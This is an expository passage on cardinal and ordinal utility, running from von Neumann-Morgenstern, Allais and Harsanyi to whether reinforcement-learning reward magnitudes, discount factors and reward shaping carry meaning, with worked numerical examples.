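In 1954, Daniel Ellsberg tried to clear up the first confusion by arguing that the new utility and the older economists' measurable utility shared a name but came from different kinds of observation, so there was no reason to expect their numbers to agree. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a similar warning that year, telling readers not to confuse the new function with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations" (quoted in Quiggin 2002, *Expected utility*). Quiggin adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied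 that the cardinal nature of their function had any normative significance.

The economist William Baumol took the third position in his 1958 article "The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal". In a passage that the economics website Econlib quotes, he said he would show that the new index was "just an ordinal measure" in the neoclassical sense of the term.

Baccelli and Mongin trace much of the confusion to two different ways of transforming the numbers. We can transform the expected utility of a whole lottery, or the utilities of single outcomes before averaging them. The table shows both for the two migraine drugs.

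| | Every attack slight | Three in four stopped, one severe | Drug with the higher number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.8 | 0.75 | First |
| Square of the expected utility | 0.64 | 0.56 | First |
| Expected value of the squared utilities | 0.64 | 0.75 | Second |

Any increasing transformation of the expected utilities keeps the order of the lotteries. Squaring them does, for example, as long as none is negative. Baumol's claim is correct about these numbers, because the woman's preferences over lotteries are only a ranking. But squaring the utilities of the outcomes before averaging them puts the wrong drug first. If we rank lotteries by averaging the utilities of their outcomes, only positive affine transformations of u are guaranteed to keep the order.

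However, we can represent all the woman's choices without averaging the utilities themselves. Suppose we give no pain, slight pain and severe pain the squared utilities 1, 0.64 and 0. We then take the square root of each number, average the roots and square the result, which gives 0.64 for the first drug and 0.56 for the second. The squared numbers are not a positive affine transformation of the original ones, yet they fit the same choices under this different formula.

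So u is relatively cardinal, in Baccelli and Mongin's term. It would be absolutely cardinal only if the choices fixed it up to a positive affine transformation whatever formula we used, and they cannot do that. Some economists who believed in a new cardinal utility mistakenly thought it was absolutely cardinal. Those who called u ordinal overlooked that an ordinal function can undergo any increasing transformation without a change of formula, which u cannot. Hicks's remark that any increasing series fits observed behaviour as well as any other is therefore wrong for people who satisfy the axioms, provided we keep to expected utility.

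### From utility differences to strength of preference

Many economists hoped that the theorem would also supply what Allen thought choices could never reveal, a measure of how much more someone prefers one thing to another. Suppose a person has an even chance of x or z, and may improve one of the two prizes before the draw. She can replace x with w, or replace z with y. Each improvement has the same 50% chance of making a difference, so it seems that she should choose the one she values more. If she replaces x, she has chosen an even chance of w or z over an even chance of x or y, and so

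½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(x) + ½u(y)

Doubling both sides and moving two terms across gives

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z)

The second inequality doesn't show that she prefers w to x more strongly than she prefers y to z. *Games and Decisions* (1957), by Luce and Howard Raiffa, contains the classic argument for this, which Baccelli and Mongin endorse. The second inequality only rearranges the first, and algebra can't give a difference a psychological meaning it lacked before. Any such meaning has to come from the axioms, which concern only which lotteries a person prefers. If the differences in u describe anything about her, they describe her attitude to risk.

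Two patients can make the same choices under risk but differ in how they value reductions in pain. Both are indifferent between slight pain for sure and a gamble with an 80% chance of no pain and a 20% chance of severe pain. The first is neutral about risk and thinks that going from severe to slight pain achieves 80% of the improvement from severe pain to none. The second thinks it achieves only half of the improvement, but she is cautious and wants much better than even odds before she will risk severe pain. Both satisfy all four axioms and have a utility of 0.8 for slight pain, so an observer cannot distinguish them by their choices between lotteries over these outcomes.

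The economist John Harsanyi, who used these utilities to measure welfare, replied to such criticism in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare* (1987). He argued that critics often misread the utility functions because they overlook that the theory disregards any pleasure or displeasure in gambling itself. The axioms support him on that point. Someone who loves suspense may prefer a coin toss between two prizes to either prize for certain, but the independence axiom rules this out. A person who satisfies the axioms therefore takes risks only for the sake of the outcomes.

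This removes one source of distortion, but the second patient is still a problem. She neither enjoys nor dreads the draw itself, but she gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes, which the axioms allow. Harsanyi could answer that no fact about her makes slight pain "really" half of the improvement, so her caution has nothing to distort. But then he has to reject the evidence from riskless comparisons and trade-offs, or explain why choices between lotteries should take priority over it.

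Someone who accepts both kinds of evidence can connect them by adding an axiom that a person prefers one even-chance lottery to another exactly when the first offers the larger improvement on a scale measured without risk. With this axiom, u does represent strength of preference. Baccelli and Mongin accept the mathematics but leave open whether such an axiom is plausible. The second patient would violate it without obviously being irrational.

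### Allais's choices

The calibration also fails if people don't satisfy the axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais designed the best-known test of the independence axiom in 1953. The version below uses dollars and describes each of the four options as a set of prizes on 100 lottery tickets. The experimenter draws one ticket.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
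| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose option 1 over option 2 because it makes them millionaires for certain. The same people often choose option 4 over option 3 because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But within each pair, the options differ only on the first 11 tickets, where option 1 pays the same as option 3 and option 2 pays the same as option 4. By independence, anyone who prefers option 1 to option 2 should also prefer option 3 to option 4.

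Suppose we try to find the utility of $1 million for someone who makes these choices, with nothing at 0 and $5 million at 1. Choosing option 1 over option 2 implies

u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10

so the utility of $1 million must be above 10/11, or about 0.91. Choosing option 4 over option 3 implies

0.10 > 0.11 × u($1m)

so it must be below 10/11. No number satisfies both conditions. The more general lesson for measurement is that, without independence, an outcome's utility can depend on which lotteries we use to find it.

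The person may still have a complete and transitive ranking of the four options. We could give options 1, 2, 3 and 4 the scores 4, 3, 1 and 2, and she would always choose the option with the higher score. In the discussion below his blog post *Cardinal vs. Ordinal Utility*, the economist Robert Murphy (2015) says that people who make Allais's choices are maximising utility, but not expected utility.

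A reader called Harold replied there that expected utility theory can still hold if we count regret as part of the outcome. Someone who turns down a certain million and gets nothing feels worse than someone who gets nothing after choosing one long shot over another. If these are different outcomes with different utilities, the contradiction disappears. This may well describe what people feel, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because an observer can explain away almost any violation by finding a new difference between outcomes. It also makes utilities include feelings about the gamble, which Harsanyi's interpretation excludes.

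### Does the theorem refute ordinalism?

The post-war dispute continues among economists who favour free markets. Friedman (2022), in *In Defense of Cardinal Utility*, points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern found that cardinal utility can model choice under uncertainty, which ordinal utility can't. Murphy had conceded in an earlier exchange that their axioms allow us to construct cardinal utility functions, but he denied that this changes what economists mean by utility, which is a ranking. He repeated this argument in a Mises Wire article replying to Friedman.

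Murphy is right that the theorem is compatible with all three tenets of ordinalism. The function merely represents preferences, the preferences only rank lotteries, and choices reveal only that ranking. An ordinalist can use expected utility as a convenient formula without believing that anyone has amounts of utility in her head.

Murphy's other objection was that people violate the axioms every day. Friedman agreed, but answered that imperfect predictions are better than none, and he thought ordinal utility provided none. That is too harsh, since a ranking of lotteries must be transitive, which rules out some choices. But Friedman is right that prediction is the theorem's main practical benefit. There are infinitely many lotteries over no pain, slight pain and severe pain, and if we assume only that the woman with migraines ranks them, we may have to ask her about each new one. If she satisfies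 the axioms, we can predict her choice between any two of them from her ranking of the three outcomes and the number 0.8.

Murphy also thought that because utility is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, economists should have given up any idea that they had found real psychic quantities. Friedman replied that the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is just as arbitrary, and nobody concludes that temperature isn't a physical quantity. This answers Murphy's argument well, but it doesn't establish that utility is a quantity. Murphy had already remarked in his 2015 post that a "Fahrenheit squared" scale would work perfectly well for ranking objects from hottest to coldest, and that we reject it because we know on other grounds that heat is measurable. Baccelli and Mongin likewise think the comparison with temperature would be justified only if utility were absolutely cardinal.

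Friedman also gives two grounds that don't involve gambling. He observes by introspection that his preference for chocolate over vanilla ice cream is much weaker than his preference for not having his house burn down, and he thinks economics is easier to understand in terms of marginal utility than in terms of convex indifference curves. The observation is hard to deny, and it counts against the ordinalist tenet that preferences only rank options, but it doesn't show that the numbers we get from lotteries measure how strong he feels his preferences to be.

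### Adding up different people's utilities

Harsanyi put von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities to their most ambitious use in 1955, when he argued that they justify utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. His aggregation theorem concerns a moral observer who ranks lotteries over what happens to a group of people. It makes two assumptions:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and so does the observer's.
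- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, the observer ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if it is better for someone.

The second assumption extends Pareto's criterion to lotteries. It follows that the observer ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018) write the sum as W = ∑βᵢUᵢ + γ, where βᵢ is the weight on person i's utility and γ is a constant. (Harsanyi's original version assumed only that the observer is indifferent whenever everyone else is, which allows negative weights.)

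A case with two people shows where the addition comes from. Ann's worst outcome scores 0 and her best scores 1, and Ben's outcomes are scored the same way. The observer's scale runs from 0, when both get their worst, to 1, when both get their best. Suppose the observer gives 0.6 to the outcome where Ann gets her best and Ben his worst, and 0.4 to the reverse. How good, on the observer's scale, is an outcome that Ann scores at 0.8 and Ben at 0.5?

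Ann's outcome is as good for her as an 80% chance of her best. If Ben stays at his worst either way, he is unaffected, so the observer must agree that the two are equally good. Ann's outcome alone is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. By the same reasoning, Ben's outcome alone is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both people their outcomes and tails gives both their worst. In the second, heads gives Ann her outcome while Ben gets his worst, and tails does the reverse. Ann has the same chances in both tosses, and so does Ben, so the observer must be indifferent between them. The expected values are therefore equal:

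½ × (value of both outcomes together) + ½ × 0 = ½ × 0.48 + ½ × 0.20

The two outcomes together are worth 0.68, which is the sum of their separate values.

The argument depends on indifference between the coin tosses, and someone who cares about equality could object. In the first toss, Ann and Ben win or lose together. In the second, one of them always wins while the other loses. If equality matters in itself, the observer may prefer the first toss even though neither Ann nor Ben does.

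### Are the summed numbers welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, which applies even if we accept both of Harsanyi's assumptions. In Harsanyi's theorem, the observer adds up von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, but utilitarians want to add up well-being, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two are the same. Both may rank outcomes in the same order but differ in how far apart they place them.

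Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which each person's utility is the square root of her well-being. Suppose we can give two people 5 units of well-being each, or give one of them 10 and the other none. Total well-being is 10 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. The utilities sum to about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second, so Harsanyi's observer prefers to share equally. The observer is a prioritarian, someone who gives more weight to improvements for people who are badly off.

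In 1976 Sen wrote an imaginary dialogue in which one character asks another what his welfare numbers represent, if they are not von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. The second character, who speaks for Sen, answers that they express his own views, reached by introspection, about people's levels of welfare and the gaps between them. In a rejoinder published in 1977, Harsanyi saw no benefit in distinguishing welfare from von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. He wrote that if Sen accepted that policy should maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, refusing to call them welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation".

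Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi without assuming that a concept needs a measurement procedure to have meaning. She argues that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow her comparison with boxes in a warehouse. We may know which of two boxes is bigger because only the smaller one fits through the door, but "twice the size" could refer to length, surface area or volume. If well-being is like this, Harsanyi was free to choose the scale that lotteries provide, and on that scale his theorem supports utilitarianism.

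Health economists also use other scales, asking how many years in poor health are worth one year in good health, or how many people with a minor complaint we should treat instead of one with a serious illness. The first method assumes that well-being adds up over a lifetime, and the second that it adds up across people, which is what Harsanyi wanted to prove. Using lotteries requires neither assumption, but it makes risk-neutrality about well-being part of the definition of well-being. A person with a good life would then have to be indifferent between keeping it and taking an even chance of doubling its value or reducing it to zero. The philosopher John Broome, who has done much to popularise Harsanyi's work, admits that this is implausible at first sight.

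Greaves accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem supports only a weighted sum. Ann's weight of 0.6 and Ben's of 0.4 came from the observer's moral ranking and could not have come from Ann's or Ben's own choices. To get equal weights, we must be able to compare their levels of well-being, and we must assume that it doesn't matter who has which level. These additions have the awkward consequence that everyone must have the same utility function of well-being, and therefore the same attitude to risking it.

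The theorem still rules out some combinations of views, whichever scale we use for well-being. With the square-root function, 5 units for certain are better for a person than an even chance of 10 or nothing, because the expected utilities are 2.2 and 1.6. For the same reason, the observer prefers giving two people 5 units each to giving one person 10 and the other nothing. So someone who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions and equal treatment can't hold both that caution about well-being is right for each person and that inequality in well-being makes no difference to the group.

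## Are the numbers in a reward function meaningful?

The sizes of the numbers in a reward function matter, not just their order, as the orchard robot example showed. It is less clear whether those sizes also measure how much somebody values each event. They do, in a limited sense, if the designer's preferences satisfy certain axioms and she derived the rewards from those preferences, but many reward functions were not made this way.

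### What the agent does with the numbers

A standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, E is the expected value, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. The table compares two pairs of options without discounting (γ = 1), first with the original rewards and then with the square root of each reward.

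| Option | Expected return, original rewards | Expected return, square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for certain | 5 | 2.24 |
| Even chance of 10 or 1 | 5.5 | 2.08 |
| 5 now and 5 later | 10 | 4.47 |
| 11 now and 0 later | 11 | 3.32 |

The gamble beats the certain 5 with the original rewards but loses with the square roots. The same reversal happens in the second pair, where nothing is uncertain. Rewards of 11 and 0 add up to more than two rewards of 5, but their square roots add up to less, because taking roots shrinks large numbers more than small ones.

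In a world without chance, we can safely transform the whole return instead of each reward, just as Hicks and Allen could transform a shopper's utility for whole bundles. Taking square roots turns the totals of 11 and 10 into 3.32 and 3.16, which keeps their order. When outcomes depend on chance, even transforming the whole return is unsafe. If the 5, the 10 and the 1 in the first pair are the returns of whole episodes, taking their square roots still reverses the choice.

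The formula also commits the designer to a particular attitude to risk, because an agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between a certain return of 10 and an even chance of 20 or nothing. A designer who prefers the certain 10 has to build that caution into the rewards.

A ranking of events doesn't determine the discount factor, γ, either. Given a choice between a reward of 10 now and 11 at the next step, an agent takes the 10 if γ is 0.9 and waits for the 11 if γ is 0.95.

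### Changes that leave the best policy the same

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's expected return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. Adding a constant c to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes have the same length, because every policy's return changes by the same amount. The same is true if the task never ends and the discount factor γ is below 1, because every return then changes by c/(1 − γ).

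If episodes vary in length, adding a positive constant to the reward at each step favours longer ones. Suppose one policy finishes in two steps with a total reward of 3, and another takes five steps with a total of 1. Adding 1 per step raises the totals to 5 and 6, so the agent prefers the slower policy. Zero is a meaningful point on the reward scale in such a task, whereas zero in Celsius is arbitrary. Without discounting, an extra step makes an episode better if its reward is positive and worse if it is negative.

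Potential-based shaping changes the rewards in a less obvious way. Designers often add small rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, but careless guidance can backfire. A robot that earns 1 for each step towards a door, and loses nothing for stepping away, can collect rewards forever by pacing back and forth. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safe way to add guidance. The designer gives each state s, meaning each situation the agent can be in, a number Φ(s) called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, she adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Over an episode of three moves, the discounted additions are

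[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy begins in s₀, so every policy's return changes by the same amount, however long its episodes are.

For example, suppose a robot can leave a building directly or through a hall. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 2 at the start, 5 in the hall and 0 at the exit.

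| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to hall | 1 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Hall to exit | 3 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −2 |
| Start directly to exit | 3 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 1 |

The return through the hall was 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 and is now 3.5 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.7. The return for leaving directly was 3 and is now 1, so going through the hall is still better by 0.7.

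But the order of the individual rewards has changed. Moving from the hall to the exit used to earn more than moving from the start to the hall, and now it earns less. Taking square roots of the rewards preserves their order but can change the best policy. So preserving the order of the rewards is neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving the best policy. By Suppes and Zinnes's test, "this move earns more than that one" is not a meaningful statement if we use the rewards only to find the best policy.

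These invariances limit what anyone can learn about a reward function from behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied programs that infer a reward function from data, such as an expert's demonstrations or comparisons between sequences of states and actions. They note that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data, much as many utility functions fit a shopper's purchases. They also examine which uses of the reward function this ambiguity affects. For example, if the data don't determine the scale of the rewards, the program can still find the best policy. But it can't add the inferred rewards to a separate penalty for using electricity, because doubling the rewards would halve the relative weight of the penalty.

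### From expected utility to a reward for each step

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which treats every goal as maximising an expected sum of rewards. If it is true, a designer can in principle express any goal with a reward function. In three later papers, researchers started from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and worked out which preferences would make the hypothesis true.

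Those axioms are almost enough if we treat a whole history as one outcome. If the designer's ranking of lotteries over histories satisfies them, each history h has a utility u(h), and the best policy maximises expected utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2023) points out that the reward hypothesis then holds trivially, because we can define the reward for each step as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. However, this reward may depend on everything that has happened, so computing it could require a complete memory of the past. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward function, in which the reward depends only on the current step.

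Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, found axioms that make the reward depend only on the current state and action. He ranks "prospects", each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from then on. To the four standard axioms he adds three:

- If two policies produce exactly the same behaviour from a given state, the designer is indifferent between them there.
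- She ranks plans for the rest of the task the same way just before an action as just after it.
- What happens in the very distant future makes almost no difference.

The second of these, called dynamic consistency, produces the reward. Suppose the agent is about to take an action. One utility function ranks the plans with the action included, and another ranks them from the moment after it. Dynamic consistency means that both represent the same preferences between lotteries, so by the expected-utility theorem they differ only by a positive affine transformation:

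utility including the action = R + Γ × expected utility of what follows

The constant we add, R, is the reward for the action, and the constant we multiply by, Γ, is its discount factor. Both numbers come from the freedom to choose a zero and a unit for utility, the same freedom that made utility seem arbitrary to its critics.

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) reached a similar formula with only one extra axiom. They have the designer rank lotteries over finite histories and assume memorylessness, meaning that when she compares two possible futures from the same state, she can ignore how the agent got there. Each step then has a reward and a positive multiplier on the utility of everything after it.

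Memorylessness alone does not justify simply adding up rewards. Suppose a diner likes chilli soup more than salad and fish more than rice, but the chilli dulls her enjoyment of whatever comes next. The soup has a reward of 3 and a multiplier of 0.1, while the salad has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 1.

| Meal | Starter | Main course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad, then fish | 2 | 10 | 12 |
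| Salad, then rice | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Soup, then fish | 3 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 4 |
| Soup, then rice | 3 | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 | 3.8 |

She prefers fish to rice after either starter, so her preferences are memoryless. She also likes the soup more than the salad, yet she prefers salad and rice to soup and fish. No sum of separate scores for starters and main courses can produce that ranking. Such a sum would need the same kind of independence as the flat hunter's scores for size and commute.

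Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore use a stronger axiom, additivity, to get the plain sum. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the diner gets fish or nothing. Additivity implies that she doesn't care whether we serve the soup before the fish or in place of the nothing, since she has an even chance of soup and an even chance of fish in both cases. If r is the soup's reward, m its multiplier and u the utility of the fish, then

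½(r + mu) + ½ × 0 = ½r + ½u

and so m = 1. The diner violates additivity, because she values the first arrangement at 2 and the second at 6.5.

A still stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, suits tasks in which only the result matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and freestyle swimming as examples, in contrast to figure skating and diving, where the performance itself counts. Under this axiom, the utility of a history is the potential of its last state minus the potential of its first. Shaping adds the same differences when γ = 1. They had no effect on the robot's choice because every route ended at zero potential, but chess games can end in states with different potentials, and the player aims for a higher one.

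With additivity, the rewards are unique up to multiplication by a positive constant, so they have a ratio scale. This is because each reward is a difference between two utilities, and differences on an interval scale have a natural zero. For example, a rise of 20 °C is twice a rise of 10 °C. But the result seems to conflict with shaping, which changes the rewards without changing the best policy.

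The axioms cover comparisons that the robot never has to make. With the original rewards, leaving the building directly is better than stopping in the hall, by 3 to 1, but with the shaped rewards, stopping in the hall is better, by 3.5 to 1. This reversal doesn't affect a robot that always continues to the exit, but it misrepresents the preferences of a designer who has a view about stopping. She can change the rewards in fewer ways if they have to represent more of her preferences.

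### Reading rewards and discounts from preferences

Bowling and colleagues bring the earlier results under one axiom. They begin with the fact that choices between even-chance lotteries can show which of two utility differences is larger. With unequal probabilities, lotteries can also express that one difference is, say, 0.9 times another. (These differences still may not measure strength of preference.)

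Their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns what happens when the same step comes before two different histories. The step must multiply the difference between them by a fixed number γ(t), which can depend on the step t but not on the histories. If the designer's preferences satisfy this and the four standard axioms, then

u(step followed by history) = reward for the step + γ(t) × u(history)

and conversely. The rewards are again fixed up to a positive constant, and the preferences fix the discount factor as well. If γ(t) is always 1, the new axiom amounts to additivity, given the other four. If γ(t) can be any number from zero upwards, it amounts to memorylessness.

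We can use the formula to find rewards for the orchard robot. Let nothing have a utility of 0 and a melon a utility of 1. Suppose the robot's designer thinks that walking and then getting a melon is as good as an 80% chance of a melon without walking, so she gives it a utility of 0.8. She gives walking for nothing a utility of −0.1, which means she is indifferent between nothing and a lottery with a 1/11 chance of a melon and a 10/11 chance of walking for nothing. The reward for walking is then −0.1, and since 0.8 = −0.1 + γ × 1, the discount factor for walking is 0.9.

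We can also use these numbers to predict another of her preferences. If a pear has a utility of ⅔, then walking to a pear has a utility of −0.1 + 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.5, so she should be indifferent between that and a 50% chance of a melon. If she isn't, her preferences violate the axiom, and no Markov reward function can represent them. Like von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, these rewards are only relatively cardinal, because their sizes depend on our decision to rank policies by an expected sum.

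Bowling and colleagues apply the theorem both to an agent's own goals and to goals that a designer has for it, so the robot itself doesn't need to have preferences. In the second case, the designer may see things that the agent can't. She can also keep track of the discount and send the agent rewards that are already discounted.

### The discount factor is also a claim about preferences

Most designers use one discount factor for every step, but the axioms don't justify this. Pitis allows the factor to depend on the state and action, and even to exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less. Bowling and colleagues keep it between 0 and 1 but still let it vary.

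Pitis describes an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Walking forever on the high path has a utility of 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100. These utilities don't seem irrational, but no fixed discount factor below 1 can fit both them and the utilities Pitis assigns to jumping down at various times. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the other routes give staying on the high path a utility of −30 and staying on the middle path −20, so the middle path ranks above the high path instead of below it.

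Suppose jumping immediately is worth 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high path, and that waiting one step reduces either value by 10. On the middle path, the reward for the step of waiting must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. An agent that stays there forever gets this reward at every step, so its return is −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. On the high path, the reward for waiting is 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, and the return is −30. With a fixed discount, the values of jumping now and jumping one step later determine the value of never jumping. The designer may want to say that jumping late is bad but that a life on the high path is good in its own way, and she can't express both with these rewards.

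A fixed discount is less of a problem if the agent finds the best policy. Pitis proves that, for any fixed discount factor below 1, some reward function gives the best policy and assigns it the correct utility from every state. However, that function may rank the other policies incorrectly. This matters because an agent facing a complicated task may never find the best policy and may have to settle for another.

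The exact value of the discount factor also matters. Pitis notes that raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant, never-ending stream of rewards by more than 10%. (A reward of 1 per step is worth 100 in total with the first factor and about 111 with the second.) Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh interpret a discount factor of 0.9 as a 10% chance that the task ends at each step. Under this interpretation, a designer can add rewards without discounting them and use the task's actual probability of ending, if it has one.

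### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues start from behaviour instead of lotteries. They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants to use rewards to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories, and the rankings don't have to be complete. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

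One of their examples is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, when the state records only the agent's position. Always going north is acceptable, and so is always going east, but mixing the two is not. A smaller case shows why this fails. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and paints something in each, using either red or blue. Alice wants it to use different colours in the two rooms and doesn't mind which goes where. If each room has its own reward for each colour, then without discounting

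(red, blue) + (blue, red) = (red, red) + (blue, blue)

where each bracket stands for the return from painting the first and second rooms in those colours. Both sides contain the same four rewards. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher returns than the two unacceptable ones. Discounting only gives the second room a different weight, so the argument still works.

Alice can always get the agent to follow one particular policy, provided that policy never uses chance and depends only on the current state. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, she can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action that policy specifies and −1 otherwise. For instance, she could reward the robot for painting the first room red and the second blue. But those rewards wouldn't convey that she is indifferent between the two acceptable arrangements, and she would have to solve the task herself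 before the agent started.

Alice can express the painting task with a reward function if the state includes the last colour used, because she can then reward the robot for changing colour. So the failure depends on how she describes the world. In Bowling and colleagues' framework, her original preferences break the new axiom because whether red or blue is better now depends on an earlier choice that the state doesn't record. Bowling and colleagues trace another of Abel and colleagues' examples to a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Pitis's axioms also exclude that preference, and Alice seems to lose nothing by giving it up.

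Inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions, and took 200 sets for each data point. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward function could express. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These percentages may not carry over to realistic tasks, which are much larger and don't have randomly chosen goals.

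Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward function or proving that none exists. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy visits each state. Ranking one policy above another therefore gives a linear inequality in the rewards, and linear programming, a standard technique, can solve many such inequalities at once. So a ranking of policies can limit the sizes of rewards, as the woman's ranking of moves between flats limited the scores of the flats. The method requires Alice to know the environment. A task may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single function for both.

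### Safety limits, caution and absolute priorities

Some goals that seem reasonable violate the expected-utility axioms. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals with a limit, such as making as many deliveries as possible while keeping an average safety score at zero or above. A courier robot might have a fast route, with one delivery and a safety score of −1, and a careful route, with no deliveries and a safety score of 1.

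| Chance of the fast route | Average deliveries | Average safety score | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 | No |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |

The designer prefers the 50% plan to the 100% plan because only the 50% plan is within the limit. If each plan is mixed with an even chance of the careful route, the 100% plan becomes the 50% plan and the 50% plan becomes the 25% plan. Both are now within the limit, and she prefers the 50% plan to the 25% plan, so her preference has reversed, which violates independence. She could instead subtract a fixed penalty for unsafe driving, but then she would have to say how many deliveries are worth a given loss of safety, and she may have set a limit to avoid doing that.

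A different problem arises when the designer is cautious about the total reward. Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and can then choose 0 or 1. If the designer strongly dislikes variation in the total, the agent should choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. The agent has to remember the first reward to do this, and no Markov reward function can require this behavior unless the state records that reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when a Markov reward function can express the ranking of policies in risk-sensitive tasks and tasks with several objectives.

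A designer may also want safety to take absolute priority over speed, like the shopper who always puts bread before cheese. This preference violates continuity. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), if we drop continuity but keep the other standard axioms and a version of memorylessness, each reward becomes a list of numbers. The agent compares the first entries of two expected returns and looks at the next entries only if the first are equal. The sizes of these numbers still matter, so giving up a single scale doesn't turn the rewards into a ranking.

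### Preferences, scores or training signals

These theorems support the view that a reward function represents its designer's preferences. On this view, saying that a melon is worth 1.5 times as much as a pear has a definite meaning, which we can check by asking the designer about lotteries. Bowling and colleagues answer the objection that people are irrational by separating the goals someone expresses from how she behaves when pursuing them. That is a fair reply to evidence about behaviour, but the designer still has to express her goals consistently. The computer scientist Michael Littman and his co-authors write that "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork" is hard. The theorems show that suitable numbers exist if the designer's preferences satisfy the axioms, but she may not have typed those numbers.

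Another view is that an agent's learned values work in practice as ordinal scores. Many agents learn to estimate the return they will get from each action available in a state, called the action value. An agent that picks the action with the highest value needs only the order of these values.

Huang and Yuan (2023), in *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks*, defend an ordinal interpretation for networks that learn by imitating examples, without any reward. In their main experiment, a network translated English into German one piece of text at a time, giving each possible next piece a score. Always choosing the piece with the highest score produced translations with a BLEU of 25.6, a measure of similarity to human translations. Converting the scores into probabilities, as in standard theory, and drawing each piece at random with those probabilities gave only 5.4. Huang and Yuan conclude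 that the scores are better understood as an ordinal utility function.

Huang and Yuan's other results count against a purely ordinal interpretation. They derived a new formula for turning the scores into probabilities, and random drawing then reached 20.0. The formula uses the sizes of the scores, so the scores contained useful information beyond their order. Huang and Yuan also contrast their interpretation with reinforcement learning, where they describe values as cardinal because the values represent expected reward.

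The sizes of the numbers matter in reinforcement learning because the agent calculates the value of an early action from the values of later ones. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 5, and another leads with equal chances to a state worth 10 or a state worth 1. Taking the square root of every action value in the later states wouldn't change what the agent does once it gets there. But if it uses the square roots to choose the earlier action, it picks the certain 5 instead of the gamble. So we can treat action values as ordinal when the agent chooses between them, but not while it is still calculating them.

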